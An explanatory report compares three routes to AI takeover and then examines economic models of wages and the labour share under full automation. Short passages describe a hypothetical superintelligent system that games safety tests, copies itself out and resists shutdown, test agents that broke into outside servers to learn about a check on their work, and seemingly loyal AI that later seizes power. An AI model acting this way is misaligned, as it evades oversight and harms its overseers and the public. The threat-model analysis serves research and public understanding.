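# How AI could take over: an automated economy, a superintelligent system and a robot uprising compared

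## What is an AI takeover, and what are the three routes to it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event or process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power to override human decisions about the course of society. It could happen within days or over several decades. Accounts of it usually describe one of three routes. In the first, machines replace people throughout the economy, and people lose influence as their work becomes less needed. In the second, a system far more capable than any person seizes control. In the third, robots or autonomous weapons overcome people by force.

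Writers disagree about what "AI takeover" should cover. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He excludes a world that has simply grown too complex for people to steer, though he accepts that people in it would have lost power. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the term only for a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent system. The wider sense, which includes the gradual route, depends only on who holds power at the end, which makes it possible to compare different routes to that outcome. Its drawback is that "takeover" suggests intent, and the gradual route can happen without anyone intending it.

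### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or operating a machine. A system that compares hotels, books one and pays for it is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. Agents carry a particular risk because their mistakes can do harm before anyone can step in, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

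Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the work that people can do. Some definitions, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cover only cognitive tasks such as writing, programming and analysis. The difference matters when an argument depends on machines that can do physical tasks, such as harvesting crops, repairing power lines or keeping control of a building. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought.

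Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, though not necessarily out of malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, which fitted its training but wasn't what the researchers intended.

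Alignment and control are different. A system that robustly pursued its developers' aims would stay controllable, but developers might also keep a misaligned system in check with good enough safety measures, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Alignment also depends on whose aims the system serves. A system that faithfully served a dictator would be well aligned from the dictator's point of view but dangerous to everyone else.

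Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Because a trained AI system is software, its owner can copy it, but compute limits how many copies can work at once. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize a state, estimates that AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. That estimate assumes human-level systems that need no more computation than a human brain, and nobody knows whether that assumption will hold.

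As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models can succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It found that the length of these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, gave an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. The systems remain uneven and still make mistakes on visual questions that people find easy.

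### What a takeover is not

AI could eliminate many jobs without any AI system gaining power over society. People who lose their work keep their votes, property and legal rights, and their governments can still tax or restrict the technology. Unemployment would become part of a takeover only if people also lost their ability to influence companies and governments. The early evidence on jobs is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between AI use or exposure and overall employment, and other studies that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

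Accidents with AI, even alarming ones, are also different from takeovers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI unexpectedly gained access to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an operation of 1,200 agents and summarises an inquiry that METR published that August. After six days on OpenAI's premises with roughly 1,300 transcripts, three investigators concluded that the agents had broken in to gather information about a check on their work, one that OpenAI never ran. The agents escaped their limits for a time but gained no lasting power over anyone.

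Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for this: the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in the world that gave them the opportunity. Loss of control can happen without a takeover. For example, a program that had copied itself onto thousands of servers, and that nobody could delete, would be out of control but would not govern anything.

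It isn't an AI takeover when people use AI to seize power, either. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, then ignore the courts and the voters. Very few people would be giving the orders, but they would still be human. The boundary isn't firm, because the plotters might be wrong about whom their systems serve. Forethought considers a case in which AI systems that only appear loyal help a coup succeed, then seize power themselves. The distinction might be little comfort to the rest of the population, but it affects the remedy. Better alignment could prevent the systems from acting for themselves, but it wouldn't stop a would-be dictator whom they obeyed.

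### The three routes

Control means something different on each route. In an automated economy, it depends on who earns and who spends. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the example of a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas do the work, and because the customer has money, usually from a job. Suppose that machines grow, ship and serve the coffee, while AI systems choose the suppliers and plan the investments. Most people no longer earn a wage. Companies make more profit building data centres for other companies' AI systems than selling coffee to people, and the state is funded by taxes from AI firms. No machine has disobeyed an order, and people may still hold elections and own shares, but less and less of what the economy produces depends on what they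 want. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because these no longer need human participation.

On the superintelligence route, a takeover means that an AI system has the final say over decisions. In one scenario, a company lets a superintelligent system run its research. The staff can no longer follow the code it writes, and it passes their safety tests because it can tell when it is being tested. Meanwhile, it copies itself to outside servers, obtains money, and hires people who do not know whom they are working for. By the time the directors try to switch it off, they can no longer stop it. Directors, ministers and generals all keep their posts, but the system can block or reverse anything they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, meaning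 one that lets its holder dominate all rivals.

In a robot uprising, machines take over through hard power, which is control over physical force and physical production. An army might, for example, replace most of its soldiers with drones and armed robots and set them to guard its bases, ports and power stations. If the machines then stopped accepting orders, the government would still be lawful and citizens would still have money in the bank, but neither could make the machines leave. Today, as Forethought observes, even dictators need other people to use force on their behalf, and those people can refuse. But coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so rebellious machines might not need to outnumber a human army or be superintelligent. They would need weapons, coordination, and a supply of energy and spare parts that people could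 not cut off.

These routes can overlap. A superintelligent system might use robots, and an automated economy would build them in large numbers. Researchers more often use two categories than three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Chin similarly distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In the sudden case, a single, highly competent AI agent causes the catastrophe through a fairly direct chain of events. In the gradual case, many systems interact, small disruptions build on one another, and nobody intends the outcome.

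Chin compares the sudden case to the 1973 military coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule and brought 17 years of dictatorship. For the gradual case, Chin uses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value. The comparison rests on the shift to algorithmic trading, which took years. The crash is a weak example of lasting disempowerment, because prices rebounded less than half an hour after it began.

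Chin's list of six catastrophic risks has no separate category for a robot uprising. Chin mentions lethal autonomous weapons only briefly, as a risk similar to cyberattacks. A robot uprising is treated as a third route largely because of its place in fiction and public debate. It is still worth examining separately because it depends on how many armed machines exist and who can stop them, and progress in software alone does not determine either.

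### Losing power and losing the means to live

People could lose their say over society and still live comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people at first receive all the income in an economy. If their total income then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, they end up with 2 percent of the income. If influence follows money, AI systems and the organisations around them would then direct almost everything, while ordinary economic statistics would show a boom. In the harsher case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as total output rises. This could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable.

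Bales sorts the possible losses by the kind of power involved. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, which includes finding food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Every takeover involves disenfranchisement but not necessarily incapacitation, since people could live comfortably without any say in those decisions. Bales expects that AI systems will not seek unlimited power. He also finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to hold extremely great power, and he regards the case for expecting them to have such power as speculative.

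Some researchers would consider human disempowerment a serious loss even if people lived comfortably. An existential catastrophe usually means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Kulveit and colleagues argue that permanent disempowerment is the second kind, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own goals.

### From Butler's machines to gradual disempowerment

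The oldest modern account describes a gradual takeover. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things, that more and more people spent their lives tending them, and that machines would eventually rule the world. He proposed destroying them all. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have largely done so.

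Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its artificial workers take over human labour, then rise up and kill nearly everyone, so the play combines the first route with the third. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

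The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea behind the second route in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took up that condition and argued that such a machine could seize control of the world in pursuit of almost any goal.

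For about ten years afterwards, most research on AI takeover dealt with sudden seizures of power. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that work on existential risk from AI had largely concentrated on deliberate misuse and on abrupt action by misaligned systems. They proposed gradual disempowerment as an alternative that required neither. Later that year, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* presented the argument at a leading machine-learning conference. Experimental work has been slower to follow. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies for evidence of AI systems that seek power, but did not cover passive loss of control.

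## What happens to wages and incomes if machines can do all work?

Almost every economic model of full automation implies that output would grow enormously and that the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, would fall towards zero. The models differ about wages, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could be worth more or less than people earn now. Which happens depends on how closely machines can replace people and on whether something other than labour, such as land, runs short.

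### Why earlier automation raised wages

Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over one kind of work after another, and average wages have risen. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, explain this by dividing production into tasks. Suppose a workshop makes chairs in ten equally demanding steps, all by hand. If machines take over five of the steps, the same workers can spend twice as long on the other five and make about twice as many chairs. Each worker now adds more to output, so employers will pay more to hire one.

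This works only if people are still needed for some steps and there are enough machines for the rest. AGI would remove the need for people. New kinds of work might appear, as web development once did, but Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Machines that could reproduce all of them could do the new jobs too. Technology created jobs while human labour was the bottleneck, but Korinek argues in the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that no economic law requires it to do so.

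Wages could also fall before machines can do everything. Suppose machines could do nine of the workshop's ten steps, but the owner had only enough machines for six. Workers would have to do the other three as well as the tenth. An extra worker would then do the same job as an extra machine, and would earn only what a machine costs to rent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes this as a race between automation and investment. In its simulations of AGI, wages rise at first and then collapse as full automation approaches. When full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse early but start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

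The final wage levels in these simulations deserve little weight. In a separate essay on full automation, Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh took a formula fitted to today's economy and extended it to a world where machines replace people perfectly. There are many ways to extend it that give very different final wages, and there is no strong reason to prefer one.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

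In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks how an economy would behave in the long run if AGI existed and compute kept growing. Restrepo sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

The model starts with a list of every kind of useful work. People or computers can do each kind, and their contributions add up:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

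Here α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour in that kind of work. If no amount of compute could replace it, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that AGI makes α finite for all work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. This makes automation possible but not necessarily worthwhile. Replacing a good therapist might take so much compute that hiring one remains cheaper. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

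Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the amount of it stops rising, either output eventually stops rising too or each extra unit of the work becomes immensely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and keeping order. People value supplementary work, but the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. Examples include crafts, hospitality and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

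All bottleneck work eventually goes to machines, at least in part. Suppose people maintained the power grid and computers did everything else. Compute would keep growing but the number of maintenance workers would not, so the grid would limit growth everywhere else. Using some of the compute for maintenance would raise output. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. Work that isn't a bottleneck, such as playing in a string quartet, could remain entirely human.

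Once computers can supply all the bottleneck work, compute and labour combine in a different way. Before AGI they multiply each other, so computers without people produce little. Afterwards they add. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

output = A × (total compute + human compute)

Human compute is the amount of compute needed to replicate everyone's work in the economy, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. If everyone stopped working, the economy would lose only the second term in the brackets. The paper's title comes from this result.

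Wages follow from the same formula. Suppose, using invented figures, that replicating a grid engineer's work takes 10^16 operations per second, and that this much compute could earn $60,000 a year elsewhere. Hiring the engineer frees that compute for other uses, so an employer would pay up to $60,000 before using the computer instead. Competition between employers would keep the wage from falling much below that. The engineer still has a job, but the salary depends on the price of the compute that could replace the engineer and no longer rises with the economy.

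This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. A violinist whose job nobody has automated earns less than it would cost to replicate the performance with compute, because if violinists earned more, automating their work would be profitable.

The transition to this end state could be gradual or sudden. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can cut pay in an occupation suddenly. Workers can move to other tasks that use their skills, but when the last of those tasks is automated, their pay drops.

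Models of partial automation also show large differences in wages between workers. In Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, wages fall for people whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine programmers. Wages keep pace with the economy for nurses and managers, and rise faster than the economy for the engineers who build AI. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32 percent larger by 2030 but wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI.

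### How small the labour share could become

In Restrepo's model, the labour share cannot exceed human compute divided by the sum of total compute and human compute. As total compute grows, this limit falls towards zero.

A calculation shows how quickly. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10^25. If computers could perform 10^27 operations per second in total, the labour share could be at most 8 × 10^25 divided by 1.08 × 10^27, or about 7.4 percent. If they could perform 10^30, it could be at most about 0.008 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the limit applies only once AGI exists and computers can do all the bottleneck work. The estimate of human brainpower matters a great deal:

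| Total compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share at 10^16 per person | Highest possible labour share at 10^18 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10^27 | 7.4% | 89% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

Today's computing capacity is far below the figure in even the first row. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as a brain performing 10^15 operations per second. That implies a total of about 10^22 operations per second. The capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would reach 10^27 in about 14 years and 10^30 in about 22. Small differences in the growth rate would move those dates by years, and growth may not continue at anything close to this pace.

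Brain estimates are also only a stand-in for the quantity in the model, the compute needed to do a person's job. An efficient program might do an accountant's work with far less computation than the accountant's brain. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for accounting alone, accountants' wages would fall. If they cut the compute needed for all work by the same proportion, each unit of compute would produce more, and in the simplest version of the model wages would not change.

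### Why wages could rise while the labour share vanishes

In the calculation above, the labour share falls from 7.4 percent to 0.008 percent without any worker taking a pay cut. Total wages stay the same because neither the amount of human compute nor the value of each unit changes. Output grows more than 900-fold, and almost all of the increase goes to the owners of compute.

Wages could even grow. Restrepo extends the model to let computers do scientific research, which raises the output from each unit of compute. Wages rise too, because they depend on the value of the compute that people save. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas limits technological progress to 10 percent a year, the model gives wage growth of about 10 percent and output growth of about 40 percent. Workers would become rich by today's standards within a generation, but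 their share of income would fall every year.

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they were before it. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced everything as they used to. They would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy, production is already organised to yield as much as possible, so moving these workers could not raise total output. They must therefore already add at least as much to output outside the zone as they would produce inside it, and in this model workers earn what they add. The argument concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal as long as others gain more.

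The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a no-AGI zone would still need land to grow food and energy to heat their homes. If AI companies outbid them for both, they could not live as they did before. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages, but replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources too. That would help landowners, but not tenants whose rent rises faster than their wages.

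Tools could become scarce in the same way. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which investors can put money into robots that work alone or equipment that helps people work. As the robots improve, investors move money out of the equipment, and workers become less productive because their tools are worse. When equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots. Restrepo's model contains no such equipment, which is one reason its results are more favourable for workers.

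Trammell concludes that we cannot tell from economic theory alone whether full automation would raise or lower wages. Wages rise if machines replace people imperfectly and the economy can expand without running into shortages, because abundant machines make the remaining human contribution more valuable. This holds only if investors do not move capital away from tools for people. Wages fall if machines replace people perfectly and resources are limited. Between these cases, the result depends on which technologies improve fastest.

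### How scarce land and energy could push wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett makes the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), where subsistence means the minimum a person needs to stay alive. AGI systems that can do any job are in effect extra workers, and companies could add them far faster than any human population has grown. People and machines would then have to share a fixed amount of land and other natural resources, so each additional worker, human or artificial, would have less to work with and would add less to output.

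Barnett uses a standard production formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c, where a + b + c = 1

If labour and capital grow at the same rate while land and technology stay fixed, wages fall at a rate determined by the exponent c, which is land's share of income. If that share is 5 percent, the formula implies that a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would cut wages by about 29 percent, and that halving wages would take about a millionfold increase. With a land share of 20 percent, a thousandfold increase would cut wages by about 75 percent. The danger to workers therefore depends on how much the economy relies on scarce resources and how far it expands before technology stops making up for the shortage.

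Barnett expects better technology to offset the downward pressure of added machines on wages at first, possibly for many years after AGI, but not indefinitely. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must slow at some point, and from then on, adding more machines would push wages down.

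Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a lower limit on wages. When pay fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. AGI would remove that limit because machines do not need food. Companies could keep adding AI workers as long as each one produced more than it cost to run, even if its output was worth less than the food a person needs. Competition for land would also make food more expensive as wages fell. Barnett notes that comparative advantage might still ensure that people could find work, but it would not ensure that the work paid enough to live on.

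Factories, railways and other physical infrastructure might run short first. Doubling the American rail network would take enormous planning and construction, while the world's supply of compute has doubled every few years. If AI workers multiplied faster than the infrastructure they needed, wages could crash long before land ran short. AI systems might also speed up construction, though. Barnett's personal guess, not derived from a model, is that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

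Korinek and Suh find that a scarce resource can turn rising wages into falling ones. In one of their scenarios, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so people always have some work left. Without a scarce resource, wages rise forever. With a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce compared with capital, even though machines still cannot do everything. This happens because the resource limits how much capital investors want to build, so automation outpaces the growth of capital. Wages then settle at the level of the return on capital, which is not necessarily below subsistence.

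There are reasons to doubt that a shortage of natural resources is near. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that this share is not noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate sunlight delivers it to the Earth. Restrepo adds that AGI could help increase the supply of energy and usable land. But scarce resources can hurt workers even if growth continues. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a mild land constraint, output can grow rapidly while wages stagnate, or fall if technology improves only the machines.

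Barnett's argument is strongest over the very long run, when technological progress must eventually slow. Over 20 years, it depends on a more specific condition, such as a severe shortage of infrastructure. Korinek and Suh also find that automating research could raise wages again, but they do not combine that effect with scarce resources in one model, so it remains unclear which effect would be stronger.

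### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, a formal response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt several of its assumptions and consider the benefit to workers much less certain than he does. His result compares full automation with an economy in which computers do no work. Today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation might not help workers. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also question whether employers would still pay workers according to what they add to output if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

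Another objection is to the claim that compute can replace any human work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a machine that runs faster than any sprinter is not a substitute for one. Restrepo answers this kind of objection by arguing that enough quality can make up for a missing human touch. He suggests that few parents would refuse a sick child the best possible medical diagnosis because a computer had made it. That is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues accept that the exception may not matter much for growth, since the economy could expand without automating everything.

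The model assumes constant returns to scale in both production and consumers' satisfaction, so doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and doubling everything people consume doubles their satisfaction. Thompson and colleagues object that people's wants change as they get richer. They spend more of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment, lose interest in goods they already have enough of, and compete for things that only a few can have. Some also want to work for its own sake. If rich people spent a growing part of their income on human nurses, teachers and performers, the labour share might not vanish. Thompson and colleagues also point out that rare earth minerals and other materials could limit growth even with unlimited AI labour.

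The labour share also depends on whether compute keeps growing, the point on which the response gives the most evidence. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI systems, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. But algorithms have limits too, and if they and hardware both stopped improving, more compute would cost proportionally more. Companies might then stop adding compute before automation became worthwhile. An analysis of computer vision cited in the response found that even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would remain cheaper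 for decades at some tasks that can already be automated.

In the table above, if compute stopped growing at 10^25 operations per second and each brain counted as 10^16, the labour share in the model could be as high as 89 percent. The share would therefore vanish only if AGI came with a vast expansion of compute, and the people who build data centres would have to find that expansion profitable.

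### Who would receive the income?

At first, workers might help pay for the machines that replace them, because banks and pension funds invest their savings. If automation cuts wages too quickly, workers could save too little to fund more of it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income generated by machines and AI can pay for further automation without workers' savings. In their model, total labour income may then shrink because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

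In the long run Restrepo describes, most income goes to the owners of compute. Ordinary people could do well even if their wages collapse, as long as they own enough compute. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, whose company works on automating labour, expect most people to become vastly better off through income from investments.

Ownership is currently too unequal for this to happen by itself. Everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly widely, but capital is not. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. *A Yale economist says AGI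 won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets.

Governments could redistribute the income. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Growiec and colleagues argue that nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of chips and robots, because this hardware would be scarcer than the software it runs. A tax on AI services would then raise less and less relative to the size of the economy. In their view, giving everyone a share of the capital, or taxing capital to fund equal payments, would keep working. But capital is easy to move abroad. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) examines an argument by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that only a global tax on capital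 could prevent extreme inequality. Trammell also sees a reason for optimism, since high taxes can discourage productive people from working but would not reduce the work robots do.

All these proposals assume that people own the compute, or at least that governments can tax whoever does. It is uncertain whether owners and voters would keep that power. Growiec and colleagues also consider a case in which autonomous AI systems control the income they generate. Companies might give the systems that control under competitive pressure, or the systems might take it. The systems might gain legal personhood, use people as fronts or operate illegally. They could then spend the income on their own chips, robots and power stations.

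If the AI systems respected human property, a human economy and an AI economy would grow side by side. People would keep their houses, savings and factories, and inequality among them might even decline. But the AI economy would grow much faster, and the human economy would become a negligible fraction of the whole. The effect on incomes in any one country would be the same as if foreigners owned the machines.

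The arrangement might not last, because both economies would need energy, land and minerals from the same planet. Sufficiently capable AI systems could ignore human property rights and take all the physical capital. People would then have only the income those systems allowed, possibly none, and taxes and universal payments would no longer help. Growiec and colleagues do not estimate how likely either case is, and their policy analysis assumes that people avoid such a takeover.

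## Why do most economists expect a milder outcome?

Most economists expect AI to raise growth a little and change employment slowly. In Restrepo's example, by contrast, the economy grows by 40 percent a year while the labour share shrinks towards zero. The two differ partly because Restrepo describes the long run, while most forecasts stop at 2050 or earlier. The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about how much work people would keep, how quickly companies would change, and what would limit growth once machines could do most things.

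### What economists forecast

The most detailed evidence on economists' views comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own expectations of AI and then assuming that a particular scenario had come true by the end of 2030.

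In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do most programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robots can unload a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best people at most mental and physical work. It can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

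Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, against 47 percent for the moderate one and 39 percent for the slow one. Their median growth forecast across all scenarios was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent average. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was 3.5 percent by 2050, and they expected labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, to fall to 55 percent by then, from 62.6 percent in early 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of about 10 million workers to AI and the rest of the decline mainly to an ageing population.

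| Group | Annual growth by 2050 in the rapid scenario | Range from low to high forecast | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54% |
| Top forecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

The ranges are wide because respondents were very unsure what such capable AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' range for workforce participation as 45.5 to 61 percent. The bottom of that range would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, which has never happened before.

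The sample is small compared with the whole profession. Karger and colleagues invited thousands of experts, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the main results. A harder problem is that nobody has a track record of forecasting the effects of machines that can do nearly everything.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. An economist who became convinced that rapid progress was coming might therefore raise their growth forecast by only a percentage point.

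### How the scenarios compare with AI in late 2026

Respondents answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. According to one correct answer in the questionnaire's quiz on the state of AI, the best system in August 2025 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes more than half the time. METR's figure for public models has since reached 27 hours, though on a different and harder set of tasks.

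In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs and rarely solves difficult research problems. AI has already passed parts of this scenario. In 2026 OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, lists that result among the signs that AI is speeding up research.

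In programming, AI is now close to the moderate scenario but hasn't clearly reached it. The scenarios count an ability only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a professional, which is a much higher standard than succeeding half the time. AI is further behind in physical work. The moderate scenario requires driverless taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can, but today's driverless taxis serve only selected areas. With four years left, a 14 percent probability looks low for the mental work in the rapid scenario, but it is easier to defend for the whole scenario, which also requires robots.

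### Comparative advantage

People could keep paid work even if machines were better at everything, for the same reason that a country can gain by trading with a less productive one. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that the gains from trade depend on how much of one thing each side gives up to make another.

Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can translate one page or cook five meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten pages of translation for every meal it cooks, while a person gives up only a fifth of a page. If customers want 20 pages for every meal, three machines alone can supply 10 meals and 200 pages an hour. Hiring three people to do all the cooking is worthwhile because it lets the machines translate full-time, which raises output by half, to 15 meals and 300 pages an hour.

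Suppose there are 3,000 machines and still three people. If the machines only translated, they would produce 300,000 pages to go with 15 meals, and almost all the pages would be useless. It makes more sense to put 999 machines in the kitchen. Machines and people together then produce 10,005 meals and 200,100 pages, compared with 10,000 meals and 200,000 pages from the machines alone. The three people add as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from a third to 0.05 percent.

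Restrepo uses the same reasoning to conclude that no bottleneck work would be done only by people. He adds that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. In an economy with abundant compute, AI is in the position of the large country.

Comparative advantage could therefore keep people in work without preserving their influence. If the three cooks went on strike when there were three machines, output would fall by a third, but with 3,000 machines it would barely change.

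### Slow adoption

Companies can take decades to make full use of a new technology. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gave the example of electricity. American factories began to adopt it in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam power until around 1920, and the transition lasted until the 1940s. To benefit fully from electricity, owners had to rebuild their factories as well as replace their steam engines with electric motors.

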